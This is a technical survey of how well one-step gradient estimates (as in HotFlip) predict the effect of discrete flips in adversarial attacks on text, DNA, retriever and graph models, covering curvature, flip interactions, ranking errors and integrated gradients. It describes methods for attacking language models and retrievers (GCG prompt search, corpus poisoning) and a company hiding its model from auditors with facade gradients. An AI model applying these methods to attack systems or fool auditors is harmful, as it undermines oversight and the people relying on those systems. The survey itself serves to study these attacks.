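Among words that lie in the same direction, the predicted gain grows in proportion to distance, so ranking by the estimate always puts the farthest word first. The possible error grows with the square of the distance. An attacker who knew L could subtract (L/2)·‖e_b − e_a‖² from each predicted gain and rank the words by their guaranteed gain. In this example, that would select the word at 1. For a real network, L is usually unknown.

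A simpler precaution is to consider only nearby tokens. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) search language models for glitch tokens, which models handle erratically, by looking for tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain. At each step they apply the one-step estimate only to the 32 tokens closest to the current one. They generally found fewer glitch tokens when they enlarged this neighborhood, which they attribute to the estimate's error growing with distance. Another reason may be that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, as earlier work had found, so a search near one would find others even with a poor estimate.

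### Interactions between flips

An attacker who can flip several features also has to predict the combined effect of the flips. For example, f = x₁·x₂ has a slope of 0 in both features at the point (0, 0). Flipping either feature alone leaves f unchanged, so the one-step estimate for each flip is exactly right, but flipping both raises f by 1.

For k flips, let dᵢ be +1 if feature i goes from 0 to 1 and −1 if it goes from 1 to 0. The second-order approximation of the new loss is

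J(x + d) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

The first two sums run over the flipped features and the last over pairs of them. Hᵢᵢ is a feature's own curvature, which causes saturation and overshoot. Hᵢⱼ is how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j increases. Adding up one-step estimates from a single gradient gives only Σ gᵢdᵢ. This leaves out 5 own-curvature terms and 10 pairwise terms for 5 flips, and 40 and 780 for 40 flips. Making 40 flips at once is realistic. To train their classifier quickly, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a single gradient to change 20% of a text's characters at once, which is 40 flips in a 200-character text.

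Recomputing the gradient after each flip recovers the pairwise terms. Once feature 1 has flipped, the slope for feature 2 is approximately g₂ + H₁₂d₁, so the new estimate for feature 2 includes the interaction between the two features. But each estimate still omits the curvature along the feature being flipped.

In the neighbor-voting model from the previous section, a node with three neighbors in the correct class and one in the other class has a confidence of 3/4 in the correct class. Adding an edge to a node in the other class lowers this confidence to 3/5, and adding a second lowers it to 3/6.

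| Method | Predicted change after two additions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient for both edges | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| New gradient after the first edge | −0.308 | 0.058 |
| Exact calculation | −0.250 | 0 |

The second gradient removes slightly more than half of the error.

Recomputing the gradient after each flip also cannot improve the choice of the first flip. Let f = 0.1x₃ + x₁x₂, with all three features at 0 and a budget of two flips. Only x₃ has a nonzero slope, so the attacker flips it and gains 0.1. The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are still 0 afterwards, so the attacker never finds that flipping both would gain 1. The attacker would make the same first choice using the exact effect of each single flip, so the error comes from choosing flips one at a time rather than from the gradient.

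Interactions can also make two flips harmful together when each helps alone. With f = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂, starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0, flipping either variable raises f by 1, but flipping both lowers it by 1. *EvA* (2025), which proposes an evolutionary search for attacking graphs, looked for such reversals among pairs of edges that share a node. It reports several for each node in Cora-ML, but not what fraction of all the pairs it tried were reversals.

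Edges that share a node are the most likely to interact. In a two-layer graph network, changing one edge alters the gradient of another edge at the same node. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* still evaluates candidate edges in batches, on the grounds that, with so many node pairs, few candidates will share a node. This assumption is reasonable for edges scattered across the graph, but it wouldn't hold for an attack on a single node that changes only that node's edges, because all the changed edges would share that node.

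Lei and colleagues show that the linear approximation makes the attacker's problem much simpler. It ignores interactions between word swaps, so the value of a set of swaps is the sum of their separate scores, and the attacker only has to pick the swaps with the highest scores. The original problem is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

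They also identify a case in which interactions do limited harm. When each change adds less as more changes are made (submodularity), choosing one change at a time by its exact effect achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible result. They prove that two simplified types of text classifier have this property. The function x₁x₂ is not submodular, because the second flip adds more after the first.

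### What the sign leaves out

Reducing each slope to its sign adds a separate problem, which would remain even if the loss were perfectly linear. Suppose flipping any of 50 features raises the loss, one with a slope of 2.0 and 49 with slopes of 0.02. An attacker who may flip all of them needs only the signs and gains 2.98. If only one flip is allowed, an attacker who knows the sizes gains 2.0, while one who knows only the signs has to choose at random and gains 0.06 on average.

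How an attack should use the gradient depends on how the attack's size is limited. If each feature may change by up to ε, the best linear step depends only on the sign of the gradient for each feature. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) uses this to attack image classifiers without access to their gradients, estimating only the signs from the model's outputs. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the best linear step puts the whole change into the feature with the steepest slope, as *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) explains.

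*Mind the box* (2021) also accounts for the limited range of pixels. Once the steepest pixel reaches the end of its range, the rest of the change goes to others, so the best step involves several pixels. By the same reasoning, if the total change is at most k and no feature can move by more than 1, the best linear step flips the k features with the largest positive predicted effects. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covers a family of limits, including those between these two extremes, for which the size of a pixel's step generally depends on how steep its slope is.

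Signs do have the advantage of tolerating larger errors. The sign of an estimate is correct whenever the error is smaller than the estimate, and can be correct even when the error is larger. In the sigmoid example, the estimate is seven times too small but has the right sign.

### Errors in value and errors in ranking

An attacker who wants the best single flip doesn't need to know its effect, only that it beats the others. Compare two made-up sets of estimates for the same three flips:

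| Flip | Exact effect | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Estimate 1 is wrong by 0.54 on average and estimate 2 by only 0.12. Yet an attacker using estimate 1 would flip A, while one using estimate 2 would flip B and gain a third less.

Some of the largest errors are of this harmless kind. When a two-class model is confident, the flat loss shrinks every slope by the same factor, so the estimates rank the flips in the same order as estimates based on the logit difference z. The 2,000-fold error in the earlier example therefore doesn't change the ranking. Errors do harm when they differ between flips. If one feature acts through sigmoid(8x − 4) and another adds 0.3x, their estimates are 0.141 and 0.3, but their exact effects are 0.964 and 0.3. The attacker picks the second feature, which has the smaller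 effect, because only the first is saturated.

If no estimate is off by more than G, the exact effect of the top-ranked flip is at most 2G below that of the best flip. In the worst case, the estimate is G too low for the best flip and G too high for the top-ranked one. For 0/1 features with curvature of at most M, G is M/2, so the difference is at most M. A gradient shortlist is therefore certain to contain the best flip if it includes every flip whose estimate is within 2G of the highest.

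Attackers often use the gradient only for such a shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes how greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack on language models, uses the gradient to choose candidate tokens for each position and then compares a sample of them by their exact losses. The paper replaces the true gradient with a predicted one, scaled to length 1 at each position. The scaling removes differences in gradient size between positions but keeps the order of candidates within each position, and GCG's shortlist depends only on that order. HotFlip compares flips across positions, so the same scaling could change its choice.

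HotFlip's beam search also needs accurate values, because it can pick a sequence of changes whose summed estimates are too high. An attacker needs them too when deciding whether any remaining flip is worth making. For choosing a single flip, the ranking is the better test, so *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares the true ranks of word swaps with their estimated ranks.

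### Measuring local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far a loss departs from a straight line near an image x. They take the largest error of the linear prediction over all changes δ that move no pixel by more than ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ·∇J(x)|

Such a change can alter the loss by at most |δ·∇J(x)| + γ(ε, x), because the change in loss is the linear prediction plus its error, and the error is at most γ.

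They computed γ for image classifiers that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, using small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 set and ε = 8/255. When the training attack took only one or two gradient steps, γ was around 10. That is very large, since a loss of 10 means the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.00005. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. Under a strong attack, the models trained with one or two steps classified 0% of images correctly, while those trained with four or more classified about 46% correctly. Training against a weak attack had made the loss so curved that the gradient at the image no longer led to adversarial examples, even though they still existed. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

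*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) later reported that a related measure, based on random changes, is about 100 times lower after robust training than after ordinary training. This is compatible with the earlier result because the 2024 models were trained against a three-step attack or with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

A failed gradient attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust. HotFlip's own defense trains the model on flips chosen from a single gradient. The attack succeeds less often after this training, but some of that drop could come from a more curved loss instead of real robustness. An attack that computes the exact loss after each flip could separate the two explanations.

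However, the error for a flip can be large even when γ is small. A pixel change of 8/255 is about 0.03, while a flip has length 1. For sigmoid(8x − 4) at x = 0, γ(8/255) is about 0.0006, but the error for the full flip is 0.82, some 1,400 times larger. The proof would still work if γ were defined over the set of allowed flips instead of small changes. But finding the largest error would then require the exact effect of every flip, and an attacker who knew those effects would no longer need the estimate.

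### Curvature and gradient-guided sampling

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, prove how much curvature can cost in a related task. They want to draw random 0/1 vectors from a distribution in which x has a probability proportional to e^f(x). Their sampler starts from some x and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every flip on f from one gradient.
2. Choose a flip at random, with a probability proportional to e^(estimate/2).
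3. Compute the exact change in f, and use it to accept or reject the flip in such a way that each x appears with the right frequency in the long run.

A slower version uses exact effects in step 2 as well, which requires evaluating f for every possible flip. The theorem compares the two by their spectral gap, a number that is larger the faster a sampler moves away from its starting point. The gap of the gradient version is at least c times that of the exact version, where

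c = e^(−LD²/2)

and D is the length of the longest allowed jump. The formula comes from the bound given earlier. Each estimate is off by at most LD²/2, and step 2 halves it, so each flip's weight is wrong by a factor of at most e^(LD²/4). The sum that turns the weights into probabilities can be wrong by the same factor, and multiplying the two gives e^(LD²/2).

One example is the Ising model, a grid of 0/1 variables in which neighbors influence each other with strength θ. No variable is its own neighbor, so f is linear in each variable separately. The one-step estimate is therefore exact for every single flip, and the gradient version loses nothing. For single flips and θ = 0.1, L is at most 0.8 and c is 0.67, whatever the size of the grid. For θ = 1, c would be only 0.02. These figures are far too pessimistic because L also covers changes to several variables at once, and the Ising model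 has curvature only for those changes.

The theorem supports choosing flips by gradient and then checking them exactly, since errors in the estimate slow the sampler down but don't make its results wrong. It doesn't apply to an attack with a shortlist. The sampler can choose any flip, however low its estimate, but the attack can't choose a flip outside that round's shortlist. The sampler also aims to visit inputs in the right proportions, while an attacker wants only the input with the highest loss. The guarantee is also almost useless for a strongly curved network, since c is 0.00005 when L is 20.

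Changing several features at once lowers the guarantee further, because D² equals the number of flips. Grathwohl and colleagues expect the estimate to become less accurate in that case, but their sampler for a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple type of neural network, converged faster with three or five flips per gradient than with one. If f is linear, the estimate has no error, and the sampler in *Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling* (2025) never rejects a proposal.

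Grathwohl and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that the choice of formula matters, and they recommend the one whose gradient changes least. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and 1, so they describe the same discrete problem. At 0, the slope of x is 1, which is the exact effect of changing the input from 0 to 1, but the slope of x² is 0. An attacker can't rewrite the target network, but can choose a type of model with less curvature when training a surrogate.

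## How large the error is in trained models

Nobody knows the curvature of a large network along every possible flip, so the error bounds rarely give a usable number. But anyone who can run the model can measure the error for a particular flip by comparing the one-step estimate with the exact effect. Researchers have done this for models of text, DNA and RNA, and Wu, Wang and colleagues did something similar for the edges of graphs. They tested the formula HotFlip uses or one very close to it, though most weren't trying to fool a model.

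### Right direction, wrong size

*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) describes a method meant to make people's posts useless as training data. It replaces one word in each text to minimize the loss, because a model learns almost nothing from a text it already classifies with confidence. The search ranks replacements from a single gradient, much as HotFlip does, although an attacker wants a high loss rather than a low one.

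An appendix compares the estimated and exact changes in loss for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on sentences from film reviews. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Estimated change | Exact change | Exact ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0004 | −0.0098 | about 25 |
| Trained, result 1 | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.0012 | −0.3675 | about 306 |
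| Trained, result 2 | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.0379 | −0.4191 | about 11 |

The estimates have the right sign in every row, and Li and colleagues report that this was generally true in their experiments. But the estimates are far too small, by factors that vary widely from row to row. The appendix doesn't explain how the two results for the trained model differ.

Curvature may not be the only cause of the gap. The formula multiplies the new word's embedding by the gradient but omits the old word's product, which HotFlip subtracts. In the "good dog" example, this omission would give "cat" a score of 0.4 instead of 1.0. If the appendix reports the formula's scores unchanged, part of the gap comes from the missing term.

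The trained model is also an unusually hard case for one-step estimates. Its training texts contained a symbol that revealed the correct class, and the model learned to rely on it. A single swap that introduces such a symbol can determine the model's output, but the slope at a text without the symbol may barely reflect this effect.

Because the appendix covers only swaps that the search selected, it can't show whether the search missed better ones.

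### Agreement over all single changes

DNA has only four letters, so researchers can test every single-letter change. A sequence of 251 letters has 753 such changes, three at each position. Biologists often run all of them through a model to find out which letters matter, a procedure called in silico saturation mutagenesis. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) compared the results with one-step estimates in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*.

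Their network predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins in each of 81 types of mouse immune cell. They tested it on 9,158 sequences from a chromosome held out of training. Each combination of sequence and cell type gives one profile, a list of the effects of all single-letter changes, so there were about 742,000 profiles. The correlation between the estimated and exact profiles averaged 0.70, with a median of 0.73, and was at least 0.6 for 87% of profiles. The estimates agreed with the exact effects better than the raw gradient did, which supports subtracting the current value's slope, as HotFlip does.

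The estimate saved more time on longer sequences. It was about 25 times faster than exhaustive testing for sequences of 251 letters and about 8,000 times faster for sequences of 20,000 letters.

Agreement depended on the kind of network. The standard version uses a smooth variant of ReLU and average pooling, which averages neighboring values. The mean correlation fell to 0.61 with ReLU throughout and to 0.66 with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring values. Both operations create kinks, so a fall in correlation fits the theory. Neither change made the model's predictions worse.

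Agreement also changed during training:

| Stage of training | Estimated vs exact effects | Predictions vs measurements, test data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 passes through the data | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 11 passes | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 400 passes | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The estimates were most accurate shortly before the model reached its best performance. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learns effects that add up and only later learns how letters interact. Two other results fit this explanation. Models trained on a small part of the data gave more accurate estimates but predicted less well. The same was true of a model trained with AdamW, a training method that keeps weights small, which had a correlation of 0.82.

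Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found an even clearer difference between two models trained on the same RNA sequences. One model only classifies sequences as protein-coding or not. The other also learns to write out the beginning of the protein, which made it the better classifier, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911. Valencia and Hendrix compared several gradient-based estimates, including some that follow the gradient along a path, with the exact effects found by exhaustive mutation. The best estimate for the better classifier agreed with the exact effects much less than the worst estimate for the classification-only model.

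An attacker therefore can't assume that the one-step estimate will work as well on an accurate model as on a crude one. But accuracy alone doesn't determine the error, since the DNA model with ReLU predicted as well as the standard version but had lower agreement.

Sasse and colleagues also trained their standard network four times from different random starting weights. The exact profiles of two such networks had an average correlation of 0.58, lower than the 0.70 between estimated and exact profiles for the same network. If the same were true of attacks, an attacker who had only a surrogate model could measure every flip on it exactly and still predict the target's behavior less well than a rough estimate from the target's own gradient would. This could happen even if the surrogate had the same architecture and training data as the target.

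### Where the best flips rank

An attack on text chooses among far more alternatives, and the main concern is whether the gradient shortlist includes the best ones. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* examines this for text retrievers, which turn questions and passages into vectors and return the passages that best match a question. The attacker plants a passage and swaps its tokens to make it match as many questions as possible.

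The gradient ranked the truly best token first 9% of the time and within its top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size used in the paper's example, a random ranking would do so about 0.003% and 0.03% of the time. An attacker who tests the top ten tokens by running the model therefore finds the best one much more often than an attacker who just takes the top-ranked token. The paper doesn't name the retriever or the number of swaps behind these percentages, so it is unclear how far they apply to other models.

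Missing the best token may not matter much. In another experiment, an attack that drew candidate tokens at random needed 900 per step to match an attack that used the gradient's top 30. A random set of 900 would contain the best of the 32,500 tokens less than 3% of the time, so either many other tokens must have been nearly as good or the random attack's later steps made up for earlier poor choices.

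In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) looked at all the tokens that improved on the current one, even slightly. They searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to one kind of input, such as text about magnets. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, finds these directions.

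Cardoso and colleagues replayed the most and the least successful of six earlier GCG searches for each of 50 features. They drew 64 new candidates at random from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and recorded which ones raised the activation. The tokens that raised it were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total increase.

Both results can hold because one is about the number of improvements and the other is about their total size. Suppose the shortlist is split into four groups of 256 ranks, and each group contains ten improvements. In the lower three groups, every improvement is worth 0.1. In the top group, eight are worth 0.1 and two are worth 3. Each group then has a quarter of the improvements, but the top group has 69% of the total gain. GCG keeps only the best candidate it tests, so it benefits from the two large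 gains even if most of the top-ranked tokens are mediocre.

Testing only 1,024 tokens also makes the gradient look less informative than it is. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the test covers only the top 0.4% of the ranking. The gradient could separate these tokens well from the rest and still order them poorly, because their estimates may differ by less than the typical error. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better ranks contained more improvements.

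A shortlist can also exclude good tokens. In a further test, Cardoso and colleagues drew 64 candidates from the tokens to which the language model assigned high probability at that position. Many of the tokens that gave an improvement were at the very top of the gradient ranking, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. The estimate probably had the wrong sign for most of this second cluster, because it can predict a gain for a token near the bottom only if the current token ranks even lower.

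This test shows that checking the shortlist more carefully won't recover every good flip. It doesn't show how often the estimate is wrong about punctuation, because language models predict punctuation often and the sample probably contained a lot of it to begin with.

Chance also affects which good tokens a search finds. When Cardoso and colleagues started several GCG searches from the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest final activation was typically 20% of the strongest activation found in a large collection of texts.

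### Why there is no single error rate

The four main comparisons measure different things:

| Study | Flips compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Swaps chosen by the search | Size of the change in loss | 11 to 306 times too small |
| Sasse and colleagues | All single-letter changes | Correlation | 0.70 on average |
| *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* | Token swaps in a passage | Rank of the best token | First in 9% of cases, top ten in 58% |
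| Cardoso and colleagues | Random draws from the top 1,024 | Ranks of all improvements | Nearly even by number, uneven by size |

Li and colleagues measure errors in value, while the studies of retrievers and of Gemma 2 measure ranking. A correlation is in between, because it ignores any factor common to all the estimates but, unlike a rank, depends on how large the differences between flips are. It would be 1 even if each estimate were 300 times too small.

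The rank of the flip with the highest estimate can get much worse while its expected share of the best flip's gain stays about the same, so one measure can't replace the other. Suppose the exact and estimated effects of flips follow a joint normal distribution (two linked bell curves) with an average of 0 and a correlation of 0.7. Among 753 flips, the one with the highest estimate has an expected effect equal to that of roughly the 10th best. Among 32,500, its expected effect equals that of roughly the 60th best. In both cases, the attacker can expect about 70% of the gain from the best flip.

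Real effects are unlikely to follow this distribution closely. In DNA, for example, a few short patterns can matter much more than the letters around them. A flip with an exceptionally large effect is easier to find than the calculation suggests, unless saturation or a kink prevents the gradient from reflecting that effect.

The studies also differ in which flips they include. The DNA comparison includes hundreds that no attacker would consider, and agreement on those raises the correlation without helping an attack. The appendix of *Make Text Unlearnable* omits every flip the search rejected. Finding out how well the estimate would guide a particular attack would require measuring it on the target model, with the flips that the attack allows.

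### Gradients that mislead by design

The errors described so far arise from ordinary training, but Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) created them deliberately in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They imagine a company that wants to hide how its model works from outside auditors, who can inspect the model's gradients.

Wang and colleagues train a small second network, called a facade, to have very large gradients at words they choose. They also train it to give every class the same score, so that it doesn't affect the decision. They then add its outputs to those of the original classifier. The merged model makes almost the same predictions as the original, but the facade dominates its gradients. For a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, the two models' predictions were identical on 99% of the examples.

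A function can have steep slopes even if its value hardly changes. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope at 0 is 10. The one-step estimate for a flip from 0 to 1 is therefore 10, while the exact effect is about 0.008. Adding this function to a model would barely change its output, but it could move a useless flip to the top of the ranking.

Wang and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier with a version of HotFlip that replaces the word with the largest gradient first. Replacing one word was enough to change the prediction for 31.7% of the examples. They then merged the classifier with a facade model that has large gradients at the first word of each text. HotFlip usually replaced that word first, which did not change the prediction, and 31.4% of the examples needed two replacements.

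A second facade had large gradients at very common words such as "the" and "of". It was more effective, because HotFlip tried to replace all of these words before the words that mattered to the prediction. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, HotFlip needed 6.6 flips on average.

The number of flips HotFlip needs to fool a model is only an upper limit on the number required. Success with one flip shows that the model has a weakness, but if HotFlip needs six, there may still be a single flip that works, which the gradient ranked too low. An auditor who used HotFlip to measure robustness would conclude that the merged model was harder to fool, which the flip count can't establish. The facade is a deliberate form of the gradient obfuscation that Qin and colleagues observed after training against weak attacks.

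The experiment doesn't prove that the merged model is exactly as easy to fool as the original. Wang and colleagues compared the predictions on ordinary texts, not on attacked ones, and the 31.4% of examples that needed two flips may not be the same ones that had needed one. A more direct test would be to try the merged model on the single flips that fooled the original. Wang and colleagues expect the facade not to affect methods that use no gradients, since these depend only on the model's outputs.

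Some uses of the gradient were also more robust than others. With the first-word facade, the first word had the highest importance under the ordinary gradient in 99.5% of the sentiment examples, up from 8.3%. Under integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. If the facade's output is nearly the same at both ends of the path, its slopes along the path must largely cancel out. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the share under integrated gradients was 47.8%.

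## Integrated gradients and other path methods

The one-step estimate uses the slope at a single input, whereas integrated gradients averages slopes along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method to explain predictions by dividing a network's output among its input features, such as the words of a question. Attackers later used it to choose flips. It can recover the exact effect of a flip, but only along a path that makes that flip and no other. Following such a path takes more computation than running the model on the flipped input.

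### Definition and completeness

Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ a baseline, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x, with every feature the same fraction of the way along. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points on this line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so nonlinear.

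"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates the benefit of integrated gradients with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient gives the feature no credit, even though f is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope of 0.5 times the change of 2 in x gives the correct credit of 1.

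The method's main guarantee is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the total change in the output:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the chain rule, which shows that the output changes along the path at a rate of Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, and integrating each feature's term separately gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change. In practice, if the computed attributions don't add up to roughly this total, the path needs more points.

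*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the same argument works for other paths between x′ and x. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because no other single path always gives equal attributions to features that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs still fix the type of method and the path in advance.

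These requirements are about sharing credit fairly, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a flip. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Another method changes the features one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but an attacker can check both against the exact effect of setting a feature to 0. Setting either feature to 0 lowers f by 1, and attributions that must add up to 1 can't give both features a score of 1.

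### One feature at a time or all together

Suppose the baseline differs from the input only in feature i. Every other feature then has an attribution of 0, because its change is 0, and completeness reduces to

IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The average slope between 0 and 1 equals the exact effect of flipping a 0/1 feature. If the curvature is at most M, averaging the slope at m evenly spaced points gives an error of at most M/(2m). For sigmoid(8x − 4), the slope at 0 predicted a change of 0.141. The slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 average 0.957, close to the exact change of 0.964. The same method estimates the effect of swapping one word for another if the path runs between their embeddings and the rest of the text stays fixed.

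An attacker can measure the exact effect of a flip by running the model on the flipped input, which takes one forward pass. Estimating the effect from gradients at five points along the path to that input takes five forward and five backward passes, and each flip needs its own path.

A path that moves all the features together is much cheaper per flip, because each gradient supplies a slope for every feature at once. The difficulty is that the slopes no longer describe a single flip. Consider

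f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For 0/1 inputs, this function is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α. The function stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5, and after that its slope is 1 in each feature. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions sum to 1, which is the correct change for flipping both features, but flipping only one from (0, 0) leaves the function at 0.

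| Starting point | Single flip | Exact effect | One-step estimate | Shared path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Raise one feature | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1) | Lower one feature | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

In both cases, the plain gradient gives the correct effect of a flip, while the shared path does not. Flipping one feature from (1, 1) lowers the function's value by 1, which matches the gradient because the slope stays at 1 until the flip is complete. The shared path lowers both features at once, so it reaches the flat part of the function halfway and halves the estimated effect.

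A loss with constant curvature shows what happens more generally. In the notation used earlier for several flips, with g for the slopes at the current input, the three quantities are

exact effect = gᵢdᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢ

one-step estimate = gᵢdᵢ

shared path = gᵢdᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features that move. The shared path corrects for the feature's own curvature, which the one-step estimate omits, but it also adds half of the feature's interaction with everything else on the path. With two features that is one extra term. With all the possible edges of a graph it can be millions, and whether the shared path beats the plain gradient depends on how these terms compare with the curvature it corrects.

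The extra terms can help an attacker who also makes the other changes. In the earlier example f = 0.1x₃ + x₁x₂, with all features at 0 and a budget of two flips, choosing one flip at a time gained only 0.1, even when each flip's effect was computed exactly. A shared path to (1, 1, 1) gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 0.5 each and x₃ an attribution of 0.1. An attacker who flips the two features with the largest attributions, x₁ and x₂, gains 1.

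This stops working if the budget is too small. For f = 0.1x₄ + x₁x₂x₃, the first three features get attributions of ⅓ each, so an attacker with two flips uses both on them and gains nothing, while following the plain gradient would have gained 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

### Wu and colleagues' attack on graphs

Wu and colleagues used integrated gradients to attack a graph convolutional network that classifies nodes. In their main attack, IG-JSMA, the attacker picks a target node and computes attributions for the probability of its currently predicted class. Every edge and 0/1 node property gets a score, and the attacker makes the highest-ranked flips until the budget runs out. The attacker computes the scores once, on the original graph, whereas Metattack recomputes its scores after each flip.

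The attack uses an all-zero matrix (a graph with no edges) as the baseline for removals and an all-one matrix (a graph in which every node is linked to every other) as the baseline for additions. The paper's formula does not make fully clear whether the other edges change along with the one being scored. However, StellarGraph's *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a software tutorial that cites the paper, describes the path for existing edges as running from the all-zero graph to the actual one, which changes all the edges together.

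If edge additions also follow a shared path, that path passes through graphs much denser than the original. Wu and colleagues' version of Cora-ML has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, so a node has four neighbors on average. One twentieth of the way to the all-one matrix, the absent edges at such a node have a combined weight of about 135, compared with 4 for the real edges. The network was not trained on graphs like this, and an attacker with a small budget will never produce one.

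The neighbor-voting model illustrates how large the distortion can be. Suppose a node has three neighbors in the correct class and one in another. Adding one more edge to the other class lowers the confidence by 0.15. If a path adds 1,000 such edges together, the confidence falls by 0.747 in total, so each edge gets an attribution of 0.00075, which is 200 times too small. Approximating the path with twenty evenly spaced points would recover only about a ninth of that, because nearly all of the fall happens before the first point. The sign is still right, and errors that shrink all additions alike don't change their order. But the attack ranks additions together with removals, which get their scores from a different path, so the shrinkage can move additions below removals. Wu and colleagues report that IG-JSMA, like the other attacks they tried, still favored additions, so their network can't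 have behaved quite like this model.

To check the scores, they took a single target node, removed the nearby edges one at a time, and recorded how the predicted class's probability changed. This brute-force test showed that most edges hardly mattered. The plain gradient assigned some importance to almost all of them, while integrated gradients with 20 steps looked much like the brute-force result. StellarGraph repeats the comparison for another node, using 50 steps, and reaches the same conclusion.

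Both comparisons are visual, based on two drawings of the graph, and give no correlation or error rate. They also cover only the removal of existing edges, although the attacks mostly add edges. Brute force takes little compute at this scale. StellarGraph's target node has 210 edges in the part of the graph that can affect its prediction, so measuring the effect of removing each one takes about 210 forward passes in total.

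### Attack results and a simple defense

Wu and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen nodes in each of three datasets, retraining the network on the altered graph each time. The table gives the share of nodes the network still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA with plain gradients | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| JSMA with integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

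In total, 14 of 300 nodes withstood the attack with the plain gradient, and 2 withstood the attack with integrated gradients. If the two attacks were equally good and the outcomes independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 240 trials, so the improvement is probably real. But the plain gradient already succeeded on 94% to 96% of the nodes, which left little room for improvement.

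A second experiment used 40 nodes per dataset: the 10 that the network classified with the highest scores, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. It tested a defense and attacks that included the one-step method (FGSM, adapted to graphs) and Nettack, by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann.

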